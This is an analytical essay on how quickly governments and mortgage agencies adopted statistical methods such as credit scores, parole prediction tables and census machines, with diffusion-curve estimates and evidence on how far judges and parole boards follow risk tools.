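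Mortgages provide a clearer test of the act's effect. Mortgage lenders had the same defence under the act as credit card lenders, but scoring became standard in mortgage lending only in the mid-1990s, some twenty years later. The law probably made scoring safer for lenders that already wanted it, but it did little to increase adoption among the others.

At Senate hearings on "credit card redlining" in 1979, critics argued that scoring could hide discrimination behind statistics, and they feared that the defence would protect lenders who discriminated this way. A scorecard that left out race could still give points for postcode, which in a segregated city conveyed much the same information. Lenders had to show that a factor predicted default, but they did not have to explain why. Senators were considering a bill to stop lenders from using an applicant's neighbourhood, but Congress did not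 pass it.

The critics' fear was reasonable, since the FHA's own location rating had used neighbourhoods in this way. But the critics could not easily prove their case against a particular scorecard. Regulation B generally stopped lenders from asking about an applicant's race except on home loans, so the records needed to test a credit card lender for bias mostly did not exist.

The best later evidence is a 2007 Federal Reserve report to Congress, which matched some 300,000 people's credit records with Social Security data on race. It found that scores ranked people by risk within every racial group, and that the factors used in them did not mainly serve as stand-ins for race. Black and Hispanic people nevertheless had lower scores on average. The study weakens the claim that credit scores secretly measured race, but it covered scores built from bureau records, not the 1970s scorecards that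 used postcodes. It also did not settle whether lenders should rely on a history of debts when some groups had long been refused loans.

### Mortgage agencies adopt scores in 1995

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, which gives the lenders cash to make more loans. Congress chartered both, but in the 1990s they belonged to private shareholders. They buy only loans that meet their standards, so they influence lenders' decisions even on loans they never see (Duke University, 2021). The FHA has similar power over the loans it insures.

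In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add bureau credit scores to their usual reviews and to examine applicants with poor scores most closely, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. That year Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae also introduced automated underwriting, software that weighs the credit record along with loan size, income and other facts. Lenders gave it mixed reviews, according to American Banker's *Highlights of 1995*. Fannie Mae's version recommends "Accept", "Refer" or "Refer with Caution", according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Neither company's software produces a score.

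Fannie Mae told lenders that they would have to supply names and Social Security numbers so that it could obtain the scores itself, and American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* concluded that they had no real alternative. Freddie Mac soon forecast that its system would handle half of the loans it bought by the end of the year. Parole boards, by contrast, had no buyer who could refuse their decisions.

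In a passage in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*, Freddie Mac argued that scoring was the fastest and fairest way to evaluate credit and had proved predictive for all population groups. Freddie Mac also advised lenders not to screen people out by score before a full review. The advice was sensible, but a lender that expected a refusal had an incentive to skip the review and save work.

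The FHA at first relied on automated underwriting systems built by others. In 1995 it began letting lenders ask permission to use them. In 1996 its parent department, HUD, offered in *Mortgagee Letter 96-34* to approve individual systems directly. The FHA introduced its own statistical scorecard, TOTAL, in 2004.

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Durand's study, 1941 | Freddie Mac asks for scores, 1995 | 54 years |
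| First commercial scorecards, 1958 | Freddie Mac asks for scores, 1995 | 37 years |
| General-purpose FICO score, 1989 | Freddie Mac asks for scores, 1995 | 6 years |
| First commercial scorecards, 1958 | FHA's own scorecard, 2004 | 46 years |

The 37-year or 46-year lag is the right one for a forecaster who dates a method from its first commercial sale. The six-year lag fits a finished product that an agency can buy without collecting its own data. The FHA is the better case for a strict count of government adoption because it has always been a federal agency.

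TOTAL works alongside a lender's underwriting software. It either accepts the borrower's credit and ability to pay or refers the application to a human underwriter. The Federal Housing Administration's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* states that lenders may not deny anyone an FHA-insured loan solely because of TOTAL's assessment, so a person must make any decision to refuse.

In 2006 GAO reported that the data behind the FHA's TOTAL scorecard had been 12 years old when the agency began using it, and that the agency had no formal plan for regular updates. Illinois had dealt with the same problem in its parole tables by employing actuaries to collect new cases.

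### Replacing the mortgage score, 2018 to 2028

After the mortgage agencies settled on a score, they kept it for decades. Until 2026, lenders selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use only the versions of the FICO score now called Classic FICO. The ABA Banking Journal wrote in 2022 that the two companies had relied on it for nearly 20 years. That count probably starts in the early 2000s, when the versions still in use came out, rather than in 1995.

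The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates both companies and has controlled them since they nearly failed in 2008. The FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) records the following steps towards a replacement, except for the last date and the first planned start, which comes from HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress requires a process for validating newer scores |
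| August 2019 | FHFA issues the rule |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 |
| Early 2024 | First planned start, missed |
| Late 2025 | Second planned start, which FHFA abandons in January 2025 |
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use it |
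| September 2028 | Planned retirement of Classic FICO |

FHFA announced the retirement date for Classic FICO on 24 November 2026 (Baynes 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). If the date holds, Classic FICO will be retired ten years after the law passed, six years after the new scores were approved, and 33 years after Freddie Mac first asked lenders for scores.

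Both new models use rent payments when records exist and look at how a borrower's debts have changed over time, not just at their current level. FHFA says they predict default more accurately than the old score. The switch took years because lenders, software firms and investors had all built their work around the old score, not because anyone argued that it was better. Investors who buy bundles of mortgages needed to see how the new scores would have rated old loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published that history for VantageScore in July 2024, but not for FICO 10T until July 2026.

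Political pressure then sped up the change. FHFA spent almost three years consulting after it approved the new scores, and in that time no lender could use one on a loan sold to the companies. In July 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders would be able to keep the old score or use a new one, and every approved lender had that choice 14 months later. The earlier preparation must have helped, but the comparison suggests that much of the delay came from trying to move every lender at once.

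Since 30 September 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have charged the same upfront fees for a given score whichever model produced it. If a borrower scores 698 on one model and 722 on the other, the lender therefore has a reason to submit the higher score. Across many loans, picking the higher of two imperfect scores makes borrowers look safer than they are. FHFA requires lenders to use the same model for everyone on a loan and promises safeguards as needed, but it lets them choose the model loan by loan.

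Adoption has been fast since the restriction ended. VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5 percent in September to more than 20 percent in October, according to company figures in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez 2026). The dollar figures roughly agree, since loans using the score rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while the whole market shrank by 29 percent. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar 2026) cites Fannie Mae data showing that 37 percent of September applications to its automated system included the new score. Many of those loans would have closed later, and lenders do not always use the score that appears in an application.

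The FHA is making the change separately. In April 2026 the housing secretary said the FHA would accept both new scores "in the next few months", according to MBA NewsLink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. By late September the FHA was expected to adopt FICO 10T in 2027, according to Sinnock (2026), *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*.

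## Comparing the speeds and finding what explains them

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began using credit scores 37 years after the first commercial scorecards. The Census Office was using Hollerith's machine within two years of his contest. The other methods also tended to enter government either very quickly or very slowly.

| Method | Published or shown | First routine use | Majority use | Bodies that had to decide | Years to first use | Years to majority use |
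|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punched-card census machine | 1888 or 1889 | 1890 | 1890 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| State parole tables | 1928 | 1933 | 1995–98 | 46 states in 1925, 39 in 2004 | 5 | 67–70 |
| Tax audit formula | 1962 | 1969 | 1969 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Mortgage credit scores (Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac) | 1958 | 1995 | 1995 | 2 | 37 | 37 |
| Federal parole score | 1935 | 1970s | 1970s | 1 | about 40 | about 40 |
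| Census sampling | 1895 | 1940 | 1940 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| FHA's own mortgage scorecard | 1958 | 2004 | 2004 | 1 | 46 | 46 |

For the tax formula the clock starts with the first random audits, and for the federal parole score with Sanders's test on federal prisoners.

Three of the lags to first use are seven years or less, and the other four are 37 years or more. The average of all seven, about 26 years, is more than ten years from any of them, so it would be a poor forecast for a new method.

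Some of the long lags shrink if they are measured from when the method was ready for an agency to use. Census sampling came six years after Neyman's theory of random sampling, and mortgage scores came six years after the general-purpose FICO score. Measured this way, a single agency typically took one to seven years to adopt a method. Parole is the exception, since boards outside Illinois took longer even though they had a working example to copy from 1933. A forecaster has to be careful with this rule, because it is much easier to tell in hindsight when a method became ready.

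### A logistic curve for parole

Only parole had enough separate adopters to trace a curve. Forecasters often use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped: adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The reasoning behind it is that agencies copy one another. When few have adopted, there are few examples to copy, and when nearly all have, few are left to do the copying. If p is the share of agencies that have adopted, r is the rate of spread and m is the year when half have adopted, then:

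p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

The curve becomes a straight line if one plots the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), against time. The slope of the line is r. Two of the counts that Sapir reports are enough to calculate it:

- In 1975, 2 of 50 states used prediction tools. The odds were 2 to 48, and the log-odds were −3.18.
- In 2004, 28 of the 39 states with active parole used them. The odds were 28 to 11, and the log-odds were 0.93.
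- The log-odds rose by 4.11 in 29 years, or 0.142 a year.
- A share of 10 percent has log-odds of −2.20, and 90 percent has 2.20. Covering that distance of 4.39 at 0.142 a year takes 31 years.

On this curve, parole prediction reached 10 percent of states in about 1982 and half in 1997, and it would have reached 90 percent in about 2013. At its fastest, it spread to between one and two new boards a year.

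Any two points fit a logistic curve exactly, so the fit is no evidence that adoption followed one. The only count between the two points is from the Prindle Institute, which reports four states for the 1980s. The curve gives four states in 1980, seven in 1985 and nearly twelve in 1989, so it matches that count only if the count is for the start of the decade.

The result also depends on which states one includes.

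| Earlier count | Count in 2004 | Yearly rise in log-odds | Years from 10 to 90 percent | Half of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 in 1975 | 28 of 39 | 0.142 | 31 | 1997 |
| 2 of 39 in 1975 | 28 of 39 | 0.133 | 33 | 1997 |
| 2 of 50 in 1975 | 28 of 50 | 0.118 | 37 | 2002 |
| 2 of 50 in 1975 | 24 of 39 | 0.126 | 35 | 2000 |
| 4 of 50 in 1985 | 28 of 39 | 0.178 | 25 | 1999 |

The denominator in the first row changes halfway through, from all states to those that still had parole. Using 39 or 50 throughout is more consistent and gives a slower spread. The row with 24 states leaves out four of the 28 tools on the assumption that they were not really actuarial. This is plausible because Massachusetts reported an instrument that was neither validated nor based on actuarial research in *Use of Risk Assessments for Parole Release Consideration* (2001), a survey by NIC, a federal corrections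 agency. Delaware had not validated its instrument either.

The choice of denominator moves the answer by about six years, which is tolerable for a forecast over several decades. A much bigger problem is that forecasters could not have seen the take-off coming. In 1954 Illinois had been the only adopter for 21 years, so a forecaster fitting a logistic curve would have found a growth rate of zero. By 1975 there were two adopters, so the log-odds of adoption had risen by 0.016 a year since 1933. At that rate half the states would have had prediction tools in about 2174, but they reached that point around 1997.

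The curve also fails when extended backwards from 1975. It dates the first adoption to about 1970, but Illinois had been using its tables for 37 years by then. A logistic curve can describe how a method spreads once several agencies have taken it up, but it can't predict when that spread will begin.

### States that dropped the method

By 2004, 28 states used parole prediction tools, 11 ran parole without them, and 11 no longer had an active parole system. Counting all 50 states, rather than only those that still had parole, a given state in 1975 had a 56 percent chance of having a tool by 2004.

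Illinois, the first adopter, is one of the states that dropped out of the count, because it gave up its tables when it ended parole release. In *History, Race, and Prediction*, Gross (2008) counts twelve states that no longer used parole in new cases.

Parole was part of indeterminate sentencing, which every state and the federal government had adopted by 1970, according to Harcourt. Many states then abandoned it. By 1996 more than ten jurisdictions had eliminated parole release, 15 had sentencing guidelines to limit judges' discretion, and all had mandatory minimum sentences. A logistic curve fitted in 1970 would have shown adoption at its ceiling and predicted that it would stay there.

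Data sets on state policy tend to miss such reversals. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 policies, and the data set it uses for most of them records when each state adopted a law but not when it repealed one, on the grounds that repeals are rare. Repeals may be rare in general, but 11 of 50 states gave up parole release within three decades.

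### How fast policies usually spread among the states

In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker tried to measure which American states adopt new policies early. He used 88 policies and gave each state a score on each one:

score = (year of last adoption − year this state adopted) / (year of last adoption − year of first adoption)

Walker gave the first state to adopt a policy a score of 1 and the last a score of 0, then averaged each state's scores. Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, show that the score goes wrong when some states have yet to adopt. Suppose the first parole board to use a prediction tool adopted it in 1933, and another board adopted one in 1990. If the data end with an adoption in 2004, the second board's score is 14/71, or 0.20. If a last board adopts in 2024, that score rises to 34/91, or 0.37, although the second board has done nothing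 new.

Their alternative is to divide the number of adoptions by the number of chances to adopt, counting one chance a year for each state without the policy. From 1933 to 1975, about 45 parole boards had some 1,900 chances between them and there was one adoption, a rate of about 0.05 percent a year. From 1975 to 2004 the rate was about 3 percent.

DellaVigna and Kim find that a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy was about 3 percent in the early decades of their data, which begin in the 1950s, and has since risen to 5 percent. By that standard, parole prediction spread at an ordinary pace after 1975, so the question is why it stalled for more than forty years before that. The comparison is slightly biased against parole prediction, because DellaVigna and Kim's estimates leave out policies that fewer than five states ever adopted. Parole prediction would have been left out on that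 basis until at least the 1980s.

Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted curves to 81 policies that at least ten states had written into law. His model adds a second force to the logistic curve. Besides copying one another, at rate b, states respond to a common outside pressure such as a federal grant, at rate a:

yearly growth in p = (a + bp)(1 − p)

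If a is zero, the curve is logistic and b equals r. The last column below, calculated from his coefficients, gives the time between the first tenth and the last tenth of the states that eventually adopted.

| Policy | Outside pressure (a) | Copying (b) | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Alerts for abducted children | 0 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| Motorcycle helmet laws | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
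| Average coefficients, 81 policies | 0.02 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Charter school laws | 0.02 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| Professional licensing, average of 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 15 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 0.01 | 0.19 | 19 |
| Parole prediction, 1975–2004 | 0 (assumed) | 0.14 | 31 |

Even after its take-off, parole prediction spread more slowly than restaurant smoking bans. Boushey expected licensing policies to spread slowly because the regulated profession resists them and the public takes little interest. Parole tables were similar, since they constrained the boards that had to adopt them and voters had hardly heard of them. But Boushey's data included only five licensing policies, and the differences between his policy types were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

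Other research on what makes policies spread is also tentative. Studies commonly find that public attention speeds up adoption less when a policy is complex. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication on a larger database, found an effect in the same direction, but the size of the effect varied widely between the collections that make up the database.

Federal money and mandates have a clearer effect. Congress tied highway funds to helmet laws, and the states passed those laws quickly. The three federally driven policies in Boushey's sample had an average outside pressure of 0.24, twelve times the average for all 81 policies. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) also found that federal incentives speed adoption. The original Medicaid programme, which paid between 50 and 83 percent of a state's costs for insuring poor people, began in January 1966. Twenty-six states had joined within a year,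 and 37 had joined within two years.

Federal money was less effective at getting states to adopt a later expansion of the same programme. From 2014 the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90 percent, yet many Republican-voting states held out even though a larger share of their residents would benefit. DellaVigna and Kim find that adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy until about 2000, and that party control of state government has been the best predictor since then. Parole prediction did not follow the older pattern at first, because none of Illinois's neighbours had copied it by 1954.

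They also find that adoption has become faster since 2000, with more laws now reaching between 11 and 20 states within ten years. But the share that reach more than 20 has not changed, so forecasters have little reason to assume that majority use, which takes more than 25 states, now comes sooner.

Lags between countries are longer. *Technology Adoption* (McCune, 2008) summarises a working paper by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn on 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, with wide variation between countries and between technologies. The census offices of Austria, Russia, Norway and Britain adopted punched cards much faster, between zero and 21 years after the American census of 1890. But these were European governments that could afford the machines, whereas the 47-year average covers most of the world.

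### Testing the explanations

Seven conditions might explain why some agencies adopted statistical methods faster than others. The table shows where each one held. The lag in brackets is the time to first use, except for the other parole boards, where it is the time to majority use.

| Condition | Census machine (1–2) | Illinois parole (5) | Tax formula (7) | Mortgage scores (37) | Census sampling (45) | Other parole boards (67–70) |
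|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two | Yes | No |
| Saves clerical work and leaves discretion alone | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fixed deadline | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome data in hand | None needed | Yes | No | From the 1980s | None needed | Only in loose files |
| Errors show quickly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Law requires or rewards it | No | Yes | No | Weakly | No | No |
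| Crisis of legitimacy | No | Yes | No | No | No | From the 1970s |

**Quick feedback on errors** fits the speeds best. The two methods whose mistakes showed up at once, the census machine and the tax formula, took seven years or less. The methods whose mistakes took years to appear, or never appeared, were slow everywhere except in Illinois. Census sampling is the most useful case because the office that had adopted the machine faced the same kind of deadline and stood to save a great deal of labour, yet it did not adopt sampling until Neyman's theory let it measure a sample's error.

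**The number of bodies that must decide** only partly explains how fast a method is adopted. Five of the seven methods in the first table needed a single body's decision, yet their lags ranged from one to 46 years. Many separate bodies can move together, as 37 states did with Medicaid. But without outside pressure, majority use has to wait for agencies in the slower half, as it did in parole.

**Protecting officials' discretion** fits the parole record well. Boards valued discretion for reasons that had little to do with risk. Gross cites a study of Alabama in 1940, where nearly twice as many Black prisoners as white prisoners won parole because white employers sent the board hundreds of letters asking for farm hands and domestic servants. A score would have made those requests harder to grant. Mortgage underwriters also stood to lose discretion, but they quickly accepted scores once the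 companies that bought their loans insisted on them. Officials' reluctance seems to matter most when nobody outside the agency can overrule them.

Harcourt's rival explanation for parole is a shortage of money. If money were the main obstacle, richer states should adopt new policies sooner. DellaVigna and Kim find no sign of this across their 602 policies, although an average over that many could hide an effect on a policy that needs a permanent staff of actuaries.

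**A fixed deadline** mattered in 1890, when the census had to start on schedule. But census offices also had fixed deadlines during the 45 years when they did not adopt sampling, and Norway's timetable delayed its new machines. A deadline speeds adoption much more when it applies to the method itself, as the First Step Act's deadline did for scoring federal prisoners.

**Outcome data** take time to collect, which limits how soon a statistical method can be adopted, but having the data doesn't guarantee adoption. The IRS had to collect its own first, while the federal parole authority had Sanders's cases in 1935 and still took about four decades to adopt statistical prediction. A parole board that buys a finished tool doesn't need to do its own study like Burgess's. According to Gross, eight states use the Level of Services Inventory-Revised, a packaged questionnaire that prison systems also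 use for other purposes and that several other countries have adopted. The availability of such tools may help explain why parole prediction finally spread, but not why boards began to want it in the 1970s.

**Legal incentives** worked when the law gave an order or paid for compliance, as Illinois's 1933 law did by funding prison actuaries. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act did neither, and mortgage lenders responded slowly.

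**A crisis of legitimacy** can lead a government to adopt a statistical method, as it did in Illinois in the 1920s, but it can also end the practice the method was meant to improve. In the 1970s a national loss of confidence in parole did both. *The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities* (Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues, 2016) links the move to more fixed sentences to research suggesting that rehabilitation programmes had little effect, which undermined the reason for letting boards choose release dates. A forecaster who knew in 1975 that parole was in trouble could have predicted that change was likely, but not whether a given state would adopt a score or abolish its parole board.

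The cases cannot show how much each condition contributed. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only six columns. Some conditions also tend to occur together. Where errors show quickly, there is usually a right answer, which leaves officials less discretion to defend. The census machine and the tax formula had quick feedback and threatened little discretion, while the parole tables had slow feedback and threatened more. Sampling helps separate the two conditions a little, because it was adopted slowly even though it threatened no official's discretion. None of the cases involves a method that limits officials' discretion but shows its errors within days. If agencies adopted such a method quickly, slow feedback would be the more likely reason for the delay in parole.

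## Checking whether an adopted tool changes decisions

An adoption curve gives equal weight to the 28 states that used parole prediction tools in 2004, although one state's board may follow its scores in most cases while another's barely looks at them. A forecaster therefore needs evidence of how much adopters use a tool, as well as how many adopters there are. The best evidence on use comes from parole, bail and sentencing, where researchers have compared officials' decisions with and without a score.

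### Whether the tools were accurate enough to use

Officials who ignored prediction tables probably did not have better judgement than the tables. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl, the psychologist whose definitions Harcourt uses, collected up to twenty studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

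*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas across 136 studies and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. A later review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the formulas' average advantage at 13 percent.

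The tables were more accurate than officials, so poor accuracy cannot explain why parole boards waited so long to use them. But the advantage was too small for a board member to notice. If an official is right about 60 cases in 100 and a table about 66, the table is 10 percent more accurate, but nobody could see that difference in a few dozen cases whose outcomes took years to learn. Tables also predicted less well for new prisoners, which according to Wenk happened in every study that Ohlin and Duncan reviewed in 1949.

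Today's tools are still only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal justice. Six tools for bail decisions had an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.7, a tool ranks a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not 70 percent of the time.

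Judges may make worse bail decisions without an algorithm's help. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) found that New York City judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of failure, mainly missing court, almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. It estimated that an algorithm could cut such failures by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more failures. These gains assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, and the field studies show how far officials actually do so.

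### Parole officials with a score in front of them

A trial with real prisoners began in November 1971. The US Board of Parole had rejected a seven-factor California score, partly because it seemed to use too few factors and partly because nothing a man did in prison could change his score. Parole board members at a workshop that June had also argued that a score would win more support if it reflected a man's progress in prison. Researchers then used data on only 315 past parolees to build a 20-item table in Burgess's style, which gave points for a clean prison record and for having found a parole adviser. The final table predicted outcomes fairly well for the 60 men in the smaller sample, but this was not an independent test because the researchers had already used those men to decide which items to drop.

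Over seven and a half months, the researchers assigned cases to four groups by the last digit of the prisoner's identification number. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency published the results in *The Operational Use of an Experience Table*. Time held is the number of months until the board would next consider the man, counting immediate parole as zero.

| | Table shown, own estimate requested | Own estimate requested only | Table shown only | Usual procedure |
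|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 575 | 477 | 173 | 956 |
| Correlation between score and time held | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Average months held, all cases | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Average months held, worst scores | 11.4 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| Average months held, best scores | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Split votes | 21% | 17% | 16% | 16% |

The correlation is negative because men with better scores spent less time in prison. The score accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in time held under the usual procedure, and 9 to 12 percent with the table on file. The table therefore affected time held, but most of the variation still came from other considerations. The table did not significantly change whether the board granted parole at a given hearing.

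Board members who had to write down their own estimate of the risk, but never saw the table, moved almost as far towards the statistical score as those who saw it. Much of the change therefore came from making members think about risk, which a one-line form could have done. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, separates the effect of the particular value an algorithm produces from the effect of having any such input at all.

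The table also moved decisions in an unexpected direction. On average it gave men about a 70 percent chance of success, while members put it near 61 percent, so learning from the table should have led the board to release people sooner. But members were readier to lower an estimate than to raise one, so their estimates stayed near 61 percent even when they saw the table. Average time held rose by one to two months in all three experimental groups.

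The researchers warned that the closer link between score and decision might be a Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know someone is studying them. Staff had labelled the folders in the experimental groups, so members knew which cases the researchers were watching. Staff also processed 272 cases without the table or forms and moved them to the usual-procedure group, but the researchers found no sign that this biased the comparison.

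### Machine-learning forecasts in Pennsylvania

After two parolees killed two police officers in 2008, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of parole, and the federal government paid for a new forecasting tool. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) evaluated the tool's first use. The tool was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each prisoner, it predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest, and rated the forecast's reliability.

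The board began receiving forecasts in July 2012, but some arrived too late for the hearing, so Berk could compare cases in which members had a forecast with cases in which they did not. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 percent of those without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. The table shows the release rates for the most reliable forecasts.

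| Forecast | Nonviolent offence, forecast late | Nonviolent offence, forecast seen | Violent offence, forecast late | Violent offence, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Arrest, nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Arrest, violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The board released men with favourable forecasts far more often than men with unfavourable ones, but it had already done much the same without seeing the forecasts, because it was working from much of the same information. An agency that published only the "forecast seen" columns could still claim that its board followed the tool. The only large change among the six pairs is a fall from 54 to 39 percent for men in prison for nonviolent offences whom the tool expected to commit violent ones. That may be a real effect, and the state wanted the tool for this kind of case.

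Berk also used a statistical model of the board's behaviour to estimate how many individual decisions the forecasts would have reversed. The results suggested that 17 percent of the men the board had released would have stayed in prison and 48 percent of the men it had refused would have gone free, which implies reversals in about 29 percent of all cases. But similar models misclassified about 30 percent of the board's decisions, so model errors alone could produce that many apparent reversals. Berk warned against taking the figures literally.

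The results for crime after release look better. Berk compared prisoners whose hearings came before and after the forecasts became generally available, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of arrest under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by 19 percent for nonviolent crimes and 34 percent for violent ones. Applied to the odds just before the change, those reductions mean that about 30 percent of parolees were re-arrested instead of 35 percent.

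Such a drop is hard to explain when the board's decisions had changed so little. Berk argues that the earlier comparison covered only the months when members were still getting used to the forecasts. But any other change in parole around the end of 2012 would also have shown up as an effect of the tool. When he allowed the time trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

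### Kentucky bail and Virginia sentencing

Kentucky's experience shows why a forecaster should not judge a tool by its first year. In 2011 the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) traces the effects using records of more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and they gradually returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial also increased.

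According to an opinion article in The Hill, risk assessment contributed to a dramatic fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey, but detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after officials adopted a risk assessment tool. New Jersey also almost stopped using cash bail as part of the same reform, so a forecaster cannot credit the fall to risk assessment alone.

Virginia has the most detailed record. When the state abolished parole in 1994, legislators wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders by diverting a quarter of nonviolent ones to lesser punishments. A commission built a score to identify the quarter with the lowest risk, and courts began using it statewide in July 2002. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the cover sheet of the sentencing papers had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the judge was free to ignore.

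Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, but only those below got the tick, so any jump in sentences at the cut-off was probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer, so the recommendation clearly influenced judges.

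The researchers then compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002 with defendants to whom the score did not apply. Sentences grew by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth and shrank by about 7 percent for the least risky fifth. These changes cancelled out, so the policy did not reduce incarceration as intended. New felony convictions within three years did not fall either; the estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety.

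Judges' treatment of young defendants explains part of this result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier prison or jail terms added only nine. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they continued to do so. If they had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four. The score gave the most weight to a fact that judges thought should count in a defendant's favor, so a more accurate score would not have removed the conflict.

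Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but after the state introduced it, sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told researchers that a low score protected them if they were lenient and the person later reoffended. Such protection might make officials more willing to adopt a tool, but the tool may then help them do the opposite of what legislators intended.

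### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The strongest design, a randomised trial in working courts, has given a null result. In 1,891 cases, researchers randomly decided whether judges would see the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. But they released people who later reoffended, and restricted people who would not have reoffended, about as often as judges who did not see it.

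The trial had enough cases to rule out a large effect, but not a modest one. If the cases were split evenly between the groups and about 30 percent had the outcome in question, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way. The trial would have had a good chance of detecting a six-point change, but could easily have missed a three-point one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions and needlessly harsh about cash bail. The judges who ignored the tool may therefore have been right to do so. This is consistent with Meehl's general finding, because his comparison covered many formulas, and a particular tool can still be worse than the officials who receive it.

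Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied bail judges who overrode a tool and found that a minority outperformed it. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges with aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the tool often jailed defendants because they lived in another state, which predicts little about misconduct before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, but it shows why a forecaster should not treat all overrides as resistance to the tool or all of them as expertise.

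Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The wider literature partly supports this, though much of it is weak. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that using scores was associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

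### Measures to request from an agency

The easiest figure for agencies to report is the **override rate**, the share of cases in which officials depart from the tool's recommendation. Virginia's was 56 percent, since judges diverted only 44 percent of the people whom the score recommended for diversion. That 44 percent follow rate does not measure the tool's influence, because judges would have diverted many of those people anyway. Near the cut-off, the recommendation reduced the chance of incarceration by only 6 percentage points. The two figures cover somewhat different groups and outcomes, but they suggest that the follow rate greatly overstates the tool's effect.

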